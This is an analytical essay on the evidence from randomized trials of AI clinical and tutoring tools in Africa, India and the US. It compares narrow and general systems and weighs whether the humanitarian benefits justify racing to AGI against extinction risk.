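A more capable system might help most by doing a different job. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI could draft the officer's notes, leaving time for more patients, or talk to patients directly. A system that listened to the consultation could also pick up details that the officer forgot to type. Neither Penda study tested these uses. Mistakes would be more dangerous if no clinician checked the model's advice before it reached the patient.

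The benefit may be larger outside Penda, which already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. A rural clinic with weaker supervision has more errors to prevent. But it is less likely to have electronic records, a reliable internet connection, or managers who can spend weeks coaching staff.

### A rule-based tool in Tanzania

ePOCT+ is a much narrower system, for sick children under 15. It runs on a tablet and contains no language model. The health worker answers questions about the child's symptoms, and fixed rules determine which signs to check, which tests to do and which treatment to propose. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, tested it in 40 Tanzanian health facilities, half of which they randomly assigned to use it. The trial covered 44,306 consultations.

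The aim was to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, which help bacteria become resistant. Health workers often prescribe antibiotics just in case, because they can't tell whether a feverish child has a bacterial infection. So facilities with ePOCT+ also received a device that measures oxygen in the blood, a test for anaemia, and a test for C-reactive protein, which tends to rise sharply in serious bacterial infections. Mentors supported the staff and showed them how their facility compared with others.

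Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care. After a week, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual-care group had not improved or had needed unplanned hospital care, so the cut in antibiotics did not leave more children ill. The main figures exclude the roughly 24% of consultations at ePOCT+ facilities in which staff did not use the tool. Even if all of those children received antibiotics, the adjusted difference in prescribing would still be 34 percentage points.

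In a smaller trial, reported in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) sent observers to watch consultations. According to a summary in *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, health workers with ePOCT+ checked 46% of the important signs, compared with 26% without it. They prescribed antibiotics in 37% of visits, compared with 76%. This reduction is very large, though a little smaller than in the main trial, perhaps because staff in the main trial recorded their own prescriptions.

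A later study, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, compared 32 health centres in Rwanda. Half used ePOCT+ from the start, and the rest began five months later. Swiss TPH's *Digital decision support tool reduces antibiotic prescription by more than 60%* (2026) reports that recovery was no worse. The researchers did not assign the centres at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Tanzanian trials, but it supports the same conclusion.

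AI Consult had no such effect. In the Nairobi trial, 76% of feverish patients in the reviewed cases received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not prove that fixed rules are better than a language model, because ePOCT+ also came with new tests and mentors. A low C-reactive protein result gives a health worker a reason to send a child home without antibiotics. AI Consult could only comment on what the officer had already found.

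The other components probably explain much of ePOCT+'s success, because similar rule-based tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda had little or no effect on antibiotic use. Tan and colleagues also designed ePOCT+ to include more conditions and tests than those tools did. A general model could be combined with the same tests and mentors, and it would cover adults and unusual illnesses that ePOCT+ leaves out, but nobody appears to have tried this yet.

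### Spreading the tools before the evidence is complete

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The programme begins in Rwanda, where the pilot covers more than 50 facilities (Africa Briefing, *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*). It will then move to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria (Health Policy Watch, *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions*).

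The budget comes to $50,000 per clinic. An average Penda clinic has about 25,000 visits a year, so at 4 cents a visit, the language model would cost about $1,000 a year. That leaves most of the money for things such as training, records and internet connections. John Halamka, a doctor who runs the Mayo Clinic's technology platform, asked in Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) how anyone would ensure that such tools are "used, trusted, adopted". Penda's experience suggests that the money should go toward ensuring that they are.

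The Gates Foundation has since promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 40% of it for health, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That share also covers diagnostics and the search for new drugs and vaccines. One of the foundation's smaller grants gives a Nairobi health charity $3.7 million to help Kenyan health workers adopt AI tools, according to Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa* (2026). The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, thinks AI's efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026).

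Other efforts are at an earlier stage. In Rwanda, 45 clinicians are testing OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions, and reporting where its answers don't fit local conditions, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. In November 2026, Kenya's government was still exploring the use of AI for clinical decisions, according to the Ministry of Health's *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery*.

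Expanding now is defensible because the tool is cheap, the Nairobi trial found no sign of harm, and officers' decisions seem to improve. But that trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who studies AI in health care, warned in NPR's report that even approved systems need continuing oversight. The expansion could also provide the missing evidence. If Horizon 1000 chose at random which clinics received the tool first and followed about 140 patients at each, it would have the 139,000 people that Mateen says a trial needs.

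## Narrow and general systems compared on the same work

The trials of ePOCT+ and AI Consult can't show which kind of AI is better, but tutoring allows a closer comparison. Researchers have run randomized trials in poor countries of both narrow programs and general chatbots that teach ordinary school subjects. About 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text. One-to-one tutoring helps children catch up, but few school systems can afford it.

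### Two tutoring trials

Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, is a narrow program for practising school subjects. It tests each pupil to find their level, chooses exercises from a bank of more than 45,000 questions, and adjusts the difficulty as the pupil answers. J-PAL's *Disrupting Education?*, a summary of the program's first trial, reports that the average sixth-grader in the Delhi sample was two and a half years behind the maths curriculum, and the average ninth-grader was four and a half years behind. Ordinary lessons follow the textbook, so many of these pupils were probably learning little from them.

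The researchers recruited 619 pupils and held a lottery for free places at three after-school centres. Six days a week, winners could spend 45 minutes on Mindspark and 45 minutes in a group of about 15 with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, they scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths than the losers and 0.23 higher in Hindi, according to Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*

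The World Bank tested a general model in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Fifteen-year-olds from nine state schools came to a computer lab after school for up to twelve 90-minute English sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave each pair an opening prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor instead of just supplying answers, then walked around to keep everyone on task. After six weeks, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher.

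Both trials express their results in the same unit:

effect = (average score with the programme − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, and a gain of 0.37 to about the 64th. Researchers can use this unit to compare tests with different marking schemes, but the size of a gain depends on how much the scores of the pupils tested vary. A gain of five points is 0.25 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.5 if the pupils are more alike and it is 10.

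### Why the two results do not give a ranking

The gain in language was 0.23 in both trials, and the Nigerian pupils achieved it in a third of the time. Per session attended, the chatbot looks about five to seven times as effective as Mindspark. But the trials differed in subject and in the pupils' age and starting level, and the Nigerian test was based on the topics taught during those six weeks. Short programmes also have an advantage in such comparisons because researchers measure the gains before pupils have had time to forget what they learned.

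Neither trial isolates the effect of the software. The Nigerian winners got up to 18 extra hours of English, a trained teacher, carefully written prompts and a partner to work with, while the control group got no extra lessons. A teacher with the same hours and no computer might have achieved some or all of the gain. The Delhi result has the same weakness, since half of each session was small-group teaching.

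The Nigerian estimate is also less certain than it looks, because only 422 of the 657 winners and 337 of the 671 losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues allowed for this in several ways and still found a positive effect, but leaving out the largest school cuts the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16. *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that World Bank analysts later reproduced the results from the original data. This confirms the calculations but doesn't make up for the missing test scores. More reassuringly, winners did 0.21 standard deviations better on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year. By contrast, Mindspark had no effect on school maths exams in Delhi.

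News reports often said that the Nigerian pupils had learned two years' worth of English in six weeks. The figure comes from dividing the overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations by what pupils in poor countries typically learn in a school year, about 0.15 to 0.21. It therefore reflects how little those pupils learn at school as much as what the chatbot taught, and part of the 0.31 came from questions about AI. De Simone and colleagues also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, assuming that each session adds as much as the last, but longer trials give little support for that assumption.

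### Trials within the normal school day

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested Mindspark in 40 state schools in Rajasthan, with another 40 for comparison. About 6,500 pupils a year used it in place of a quarter to a half of their maths and Hindi lessons, though older classes also lost some time in other subjects. The trial therefore comes closer to testing whether the program teaches better than an ordinary lesson. Over 18 months, pupils with Mindspark learned about 50% more in maths and about two-thirds more in Hindi than the control group.

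Google and the non-profit Fab AI did something similar with a general model in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half the classes used the Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and all the teachers had the same training. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside organization wrote and ran the tests. The result has a wide margin of error, from 0.03 to 0.49.

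The longest trial of a language-model tutor took place in 18 Tennessee schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed struggling pupils who practised maths on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The control group had its usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software.

| Trial | System | Lesson time | Length | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
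| Delhi | Mindspark | Extra | 4.5 months | Maths 0.37, Hindi 0.23 |
| Benin City | GPT-4 chatbot | Extra | 6 weeks | English 0.23, whole test 0.31 |
| Rajasthan | Mindspark | Mostly replaced lessons | 18 months | Maths 0.22, Hindi 0.20 |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini chatbot | Replaced lessons | 8 weeks | Maths 0.26 |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with chatbot | Replaced lessons | Per school year | Maths 0.06–0.08 |

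After 30 months in Rajasthan, the gains had reached only 0.24 in maths and 0.21 in Hindi. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that pupils keep 60 to 70% of a gain from one year to the next, so a programme has to keep teaching just to maintain its gains. The eight-week result from Sierra Leone may shrink in the same way.

Mindspark helped weak and strong pupils about equally, while the general systems helped stronger pupils more. In Sierra Leone, a pupil one standard deviation above the average in maths gained about 0.45, and one equally far below gained only about 0.06. Stronger pupils also gained more in Nigeria. This may be because Mindspark finds a pupil's level and sets questions to match, while a chatbot relies more on the pupil to read well and ask good questions. The classes differed too much to be sure, but if the pattern holds, a general model could give the least help to the children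 who most need a tutor.

### The same program with and without a chatbot

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. More than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee spent one class on the same maths website, with videos, exercises and worked solutions. For a randomly chosen half, the site also had a language-model tutor. Some pupils, separately chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

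Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more of them correctly. After a mistake, they needed fewer attempts to get a right answer. On a test a week later, the tutor's benefit was clearest among pupils who had faced the three-in-a-row rule. They scored about three percentage points higher than similar pupils without the tutor on the first type of exercise they had practised, a borderline statistically significant difference. They scored essentially the same on the corresponding exercise they had not practised. The trial lasted only one class, but the results suggest that the general model modestly improved a good narrow program.

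In the two-year Tennessee trial, the gains were close to what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without any AI. This may be because pupils made little use of Khanmigo, its AI tutor. In the message records, the typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested prompt. A more capable model would have had little chance to help these pupils.

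Access to a chatbot can also harm learning. In a Turkish trial that Oreopoulos and colleagues describe, high-school pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems than pupils with no AI but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm but learned no more than those with no AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that when the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, the assistant lowered students' grades.

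*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, AI Hub for Education, 2026) reviews 52 studies of AI's effects in schools, up from 20 in March. It finds the evidence more favourable where students use AI to study than where AI does the work for them, but neither use consistently improves learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that the benefits depend on the teaching built around the model and on whether learners engage with it.

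### Where each kind leads in 2026

Narrow systems still do best at some tasks where developers have a large archive of one kind of measurement. Google DeepMind's hurricane model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Through early September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the official American ones, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

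*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

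General models lead in work that people do with words, symbols and code, where building a separate program for each theorem or piece of software would be impractical. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all by one unreleased model. The company had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November, the evaluator METR reported that the best public models complete half of the software test tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

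General-purpose models are beginning to do work that once seemed certain to need specialized systems, such as controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Specialized systems may still be more reliable. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid running the company's robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and the first figure comes from a simulation.

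The work in the earlier cases divides fairly clearly into tasks that suit narrow tools and tasks that need more general systems. Reading X-rays and forecasting rain suit narrow tools because they resemble reading mammograms and forecasting hurricanes. AlphaFold belongs in the same group because it learned from decades of laboratory measurements of proteins. Advising a clinical officer or a farmer needs a more general system because it involves too many kinds of questions for a program that does only one thing.

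### What each kind costs

Narrow tools need separate data, developers and upkeep for each task. Mindspark's question bank is a large investment, and each new subject or language requires more questions. The Nigerian programme needed only lesson guides and prompts. The company behind a general model spreads the cost of training it over hundreds of millions of users, many of them in rich countries, so a school in Benin City can use it for little or nothing.

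The narrow tool can still be cheaper if enough people use it. Suppose writing a program for one subject in one language costs $500,000 and running it costs $1 per pupil, while adapting a general model costs $20,000 and running it costs $3 per pupil. With these invented figures, the narrow program is cheaper above 240,000 pupils, so it would suit maths in Hindi but not in Edo, the main local language of Benin City.

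General models also reduce the cost of making narrow tools, because they can write the code and draft the questions. If that cut the $500,000 development cost to $50,000, the narrow program would become cheaper than the general system above 15,000 pupils. The finished program could run offline on a cheap tablet, as Mindspark can, which would help in places like Benin City, where power cuts and internet failures were common. But a general model can't supply chest X-rays from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so narrow tools that need such data will stay expensive to build.

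General and narrow systems also differ in upkeep. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind Gemini six weeks into the trial, and the classes got the better version without any extra work. A clinic might not want an automatic change like this, because nobody would have tested the new model on its patients. A general model's owner can also raise the price or withdraw the free version.

In both tutoring programmes, though, software was a small part of the cost. Mindspark in Rajasthan cost $25 to $41 per pupil a year, including a $2 licence fee. Most of the rest went on computers, repairs and staff. The chatbot in Nigeria was free, but judging by the trial's own cost figures, six weeks of sessions cost roughly $50 to $60 per pupil. The largest saving came from running Mindspark in existing schools, which cost over three-quarters less than the $180 per pupil a year spent at after-school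 centres in Delhi. The gains in schools were about half as large over a similar period, so each dollar bought about twice as much learning.

### African and South Asian languages

General models work in far more languages than anyone has built tutors for, but not equally well. OpenAI has published its own models' results on exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. In Yoruba, GPT-4o answered about 62% correctly in 2024, and GPT-5 about 81% in 2025. GPT-5 scored about 90% in Hindi. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further.

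Tuning a model for a particular language has not reliably improved its performance. *MILU* (Verma et al., 2024) tested models on questions from Indian exams in 11 languages. GPT-4o did best, answering just over 70% correctly, while models tuned for particular Indian languages did only slightly better than guessing. Most of the tuned models were small, so size explains part of the difference. The result still favours general models, because they can apply in Hindi what they learned from English text.

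Answering exam questions is easier than teaching a child who mixes two languages or speaks a dialect. Students in the Nigerian trial studied English, so the trial did not test tutoring in Edo or Yoruba.

### The weak-link formula

Economists call bottlenecks like those in the earlier cases weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest part. A simple formula shows how they limit the benefit of better AI:

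Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/D)

Y is the benefit that reaches people, C is the capability of the technology, and D is delivery, meaning complements such as staff, supplies and money. All three start at 1.

| Capability (C) | Delivery (D) | Benefit (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 |

Raising capability tenfold shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the second at 0.5, so the benefit rises only to 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.82. Even unlimited capability could at most double the original benefit. Doubling delivery after the tenfold gain lifts the benefit from 1.82 to 3.33, an increase of 83%. Without that gain, the same doubling would have added only 33%. Better AI therefore makes spending on clinics and schools more worthwhile.

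The formula is a special case of one that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for the American economy. Its important assumption is an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. The tenfold gain in capability would raise the benefit to 3.16 at an elasticity of 1, and to 5.5 if capability could fully replace delivery. The paper cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, but nobody appears to have measured the elasticity for an AI system and a rural clinic. The equal weights are also arbitrary.

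*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's example of weak links. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because computers took over calculation and people still had to do the rest of the work.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates favour general AI more than the formula suggests. They estimate that 87% of American business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they already did in 1950. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, and little came from making them better at the same ones. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". But if it is even roughly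 right, a system that can take over one task after another is worth much more than a perfect tool for a single task.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines handle the vast majority of weak links. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues past trends and American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth becomes explosive around 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weak-links argument. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts earlier automation, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

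### Can AI strengthen delivery or replace missing staff?

The formula treats delivery as something AI can't change, and that is its weakest point. Suppose delivery consists equally of staff (S) and of materials and money (M):

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.25/S + 0.25/M)

A tenfold gain in capability alone still gives a benefit of 1.82. If AI also did the work of the missing staff, raising S to 10, the benefit would reach 3.08. The limit would then be 4, because somebody would still have to pay for drugs, electricity and computers. The benefit therefore depends more on how far AI can replace staff than on how much better it becomes at the job it already does.

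There is good evidence that AI can replace a tutor's explanations. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, with 2,383 participants. The learning gains were statistically equivalent, and one AI tutor produced the same gain as an expert human at about 1/918 of the cost. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a smaller British trial in which human tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted for 165 pupils. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts with at most two characters changed, and the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

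But school staff do more than explain. Each school in Rajasthan had an assistant who was paid about $150 a month to look after the computers and did no teaching. In the third year, the programme made each assistant cover three or four schools, and pupils' use of Mindspark fell by about half. The software recorded the drop, so the organizers could press schools to fix it, and use recovered within a few months. Use over the whole year was still about 15% lower, and pupils seem to have learned less. Better explanations would not have made up for the assistant's absence, although automatic records helped the organizers manage with fewer staff.

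AI may also become better at holding pupils' attention. Barshay describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor in Arizona that talks to pupils through a cartoon of their teacher and speaks Spanish and six other languages. Half of the 6,000 pupils in the study solved at least two problems a week with it, whereas typically only about 5% of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Two problems a week is not much, however, and only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week. Those who used it more had higher test scores, but they may already have been keener on maths.

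A study in Ghana comes closest to an African test of a tutor without a teacher. According to De Simone and colleagues, Henkel and colleagues found in 2024 that pupils who could use a maths chatbot on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils who could not. The pupils studied independently with the chatbot, but at school, where adults set aside the time and supplied the phones.

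Replacing health workers would be harder, because much of their work is physical. A chatbot can tell a mother when her child's next malaria vaccine is due, but somebody has to give the injection. A robot might do that one day, but a model that fails in 39 of 100 simulated attempts at simpler tasks is not ready. Even when the work is only giving advice, the use of AI Consult in Nairobi suggests that staff have to be willing to act on it.

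## Does the promise to the poor justify a race to AGI?

Poor countries would gain far more from AI that could do the work of missing nurses and teachers than from AI that only advises the ones they have. This hope supports a broader humanitarian argument for building AGI as fast as possible, which has five premises:

1. Poverty and disease do harm on a vast scale.
2. Cutting that harm substantially takes general AI beyond today's.
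3. The benefits would reach poor people soon after the invention.
4. Slowing down would delay the benefits, and nothing else could replace them in the meantime.
5. The lives saved by hurrying outweigh any extra risk of catastrophe that hurrying brings.

The most persuasive version of the argument is that AGI would greatly increase the number of researchers. Tens of thousands of top scientists now work on the main causes of death, and every field has promising problems that nobody has time to study. AGI could run as hundreds of millions of copies, each at least as good as those scientists. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 might then expect one within years of AGI's arrival. Some people who make this argument still want to slow AGI development, because the worst accidents would be irreversible.

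The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about advanced AI, takes the argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, so refusing is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a breakthrough nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

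### Which deaths the argument counts

An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), the United Nations report behind that figure, reports another 2.1 million deaths among older children and young people. Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia bear the heaviest burden.

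WHO says that proven, low-cost interventions and good care could prevent most deaths of children under five. These deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, without AGI. Progress has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, possibly because the easiest gains have been made. Nearly half of the children who die are newborns, and many of them need skilled care around birth. AI that supplied some of that skill cheaply would help, but today's general models might be good enough for much of the work if clinics could use them well.

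Young children account for about 13,000 of the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom counts, or roughly 8%. Most of the others are adults with illnesses linked to age, and medicine has no cure for ageing, dementia or many cancers. It is much more plausible that preventing these deaths requires more capable AI. But they occur in rich and poor countries alike, and patients in rich countries would probably get the new treatments first. Someone who speaks of dying children and then counts every death in the world is using the moral appeal of saving children to support a total made up mostly of adult deaths.

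Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should replace AGI as its main goal with many specific goals, chosen with people from other disciplines and communities. They warn of "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody will have to make anyway. The promise that AGI will end malaria can similarly let donors avoid deciding which vaccine to fund now. Still, a vague goal can have useful results. The chatbots that helped pupils in Benin City and clinical officers in Nairobi came from companies trying to build AGI.

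### When an earlier invention helps

Sceptics often answer the humanitarian argument by pointing out how slowly technology reaches the poor. That is not enough. If a treatment always takes 30 years to reach a village, then inventing it a year earlier still gets it there a year earlier. The sceptic has to show that the benefit would wait for something else, such as a clinic or a budget, that will be ready only at a later date. A simple formula covers both possibilities:

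date of benefit = the later of (invention + lag) and (complements ready)

The table assumes a lag of ten years.

| When complements are ready | Invented in 2035 | Invented in 2034 | Invented in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2038 | Benefit in 2045 | 2044 | 2040 |
| 2042 | Benefit in 2045 | 2044 | 2042 |
| 2050 | Benefit in 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

If the complements are ready by 2038, each year by which AGI arrives sooner brings the benefit a year sooner. If they are ready in 2042, only the first three years of a five-year speedup help. If they are not ready until 2050, even a five-year speedup gains nothing.

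High-yield crops come closest to the top row of the table, which is why the estimated cost of delaying them was so large. Donor money for HIV drugs came partly because the drugs existed, so earlier drugs might have brought earlier money. HIV drugs may therefore not belong in the bottom row, even though their use was delayed until that money arrived. An invention can make its complements arrive sooner, and the formula leaves this out if it treats their arrival date as fixed.

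AGI might do the same on a larger scale. Millions of AI planners working around the clock could find spare factory capacity, train new workers and advise each health worker during a vaccination campaign. They would help less where money or political will is lacking, although faster economic growth would eventually provide more money.

The complements also won't be ready everywhere at the same time. One district may have a working clinic while the next has none, so getting AGI a year sooner would help some people and not others. Suppose AGI could prevent half of the roughly five million yearly deaths of young children, and 40% of those preventable deaths are in places where nothing else would delay the benefit. Getting AGI a year sooner would then save about one million of those five million children.

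Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Yet in his models, the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence arrives and works as intended. Adding a fixed delay would not weaken his case for haste much, but the case would be much weaker if the benefits had to wait for the other inputs needed to deliver them, a possibility the models leave out.

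### What a slowdown would delay

A slowdown at the frontier would not take AI away from the people who already use it. Clinics could keep adopting existing models, and developers could keep building narrow tools. Clinics still have plenty of catching up to do. The Nairobi trial, for example, reported results in 2026 for a model from 2024.

Defenders of racing can reply that competition to build the best model produces cheap general tools as a by-product. No charity could have afforded to train GPT-4o for Kenyan clinics. The clinics got it cheaply because OpenAI had built it to win customers in rich countries. If that competition stopped, poor countries might lose the cheap copies that follow. Free chatbots may also depend on investors' hopes for future models, so a slowdown could make even today's tools more expensive.

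This is a good argument, but it supports competition in general better than it supports a race to AGI. Companies that could not train a more powerful model would still have reason to make their existing ones cheaper, faster and better at Yoruba. Those improvements may help a clinic with a slow connection more than another advance in mathematics would. The race also has harmful side effects, such as the memory shortage that has made smartphones more expensive. The argument is strongest for jobs that no current model can do safely, such as seeing patients in a village without a health worker.

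Proven health programmes are another substitute. If one can save a life for $5,000, which is within the range charity evaluators usually give for malaria prevention, a billion dollars would save about 200,000 lives, or fewer if the cheapest opportunities ran out first. For comparison, HIV funding in poorer countries fell by $1.2 billion in 2025.

Most of the money spent on AGI would never go to malaria prevention, because it comes from investors who expect a profit. The comparison with malaria prevention is therefore a weak objection to private investment, but it matters for governments and charities. A donor who spends a billion dollars on AI for humanitarian reasons should expect it to save more than the 200,000 lives that malaria prevention could save for the same money, or to do as much good in some other way.

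Research can meet that standard, and the international crop centres probably did, on budgets of a few hundred million dollars a year. But they worked on specific crops for people who could not pay, and the same reasoning would support more money for malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, with or without AI. A government that cites dying children as a reason to hurry towards AGI while cutting programmes known to save them needs another justification.

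### How much extra risk a year is worth

Suppose that hurrying brings the benefits of AGI forward by one year but makes human extinction somewhat more likely. If every life counts equally, haste breaks even when:

added risk of extinction = lives saved by a year's haste ÷ people alive

With 8.2 billion people alive, the results are as follows.

| What a year's haste would prevent | Lives saved | Break-even added risk |
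|---|---|---|
| Half of young children's deaths, in the 40% of cases where nothing else causes delay | 1 million | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,200 |
| All deaths of young children | 5 million | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600 |
| All deaths from any cause | 60 million | 0.7%, or about 1 in 140 |

The risk added by racing to AGI is the part that an extra year of safety work would have removed. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and another year would cut that risk by a tenth, haste adds one percentage point, which is more than any of the break-even figures. If the total risk is 1% and another year would still cut it by a tenth, haste adds 0.1 percentage points. That is too much if the gain is saving young children's lives, but acceptable if the gain is an end to all death.

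Waiting may also fail to make AI safer. Researchers might learn little in the extra year, or a careful company might lose its lead to a reckless one. If hurrying adds no risk, even a small humanitarian benefit justifies it. A lower risk of extinction, if hurrying brings one, is a stronger reason to hurry than any benefit to the poor.

These results depend on several assumptions, and by far the most important is how many lives reaching AGI a year sooner would save. The acceptable risk is sixty times as high in the bottom row of the table as in the top row.

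Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the break-even risk. A child saved from malaria might gain 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left to lose, so the figure for young children rises from 0.06% to about 0.09%. The figure for all deaths falls from 0.7%, because most people die old. It would be about 0.2% if better medicine gave each of them ten more years. If AGI ended ageing, the figure would return to 0.7%, because everyone killed in a catastrophe would also lose the centuries they could have lived.

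Poverty also harms people without killing them. If the crops had come later, for example, people would have lost income. But even if the extra income from getting AGI a year sooner were worth as much as the lives of all five million children, the break-even risk would only double, to about 0.12%.

Counting future generations lowers the break-even risk much more. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with 130 million births a year. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 138 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.004% for young children's deaths and 0.04% for all deaths. Governments rarely give much weight to people who may live centuries from now, as supporters of moving quickly can point out, but most people would probably still see extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

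### Why Bostrom accepts much larger risks

Bostrom reaches far higher figures, partly because his simplest model asks whether to launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

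This holds for any risk below 97%. Using the same formula with smaller gains shows that the result depends almost entirely on the assumed length of life.

| Extra years for the average person | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,360 | 97% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 5% |

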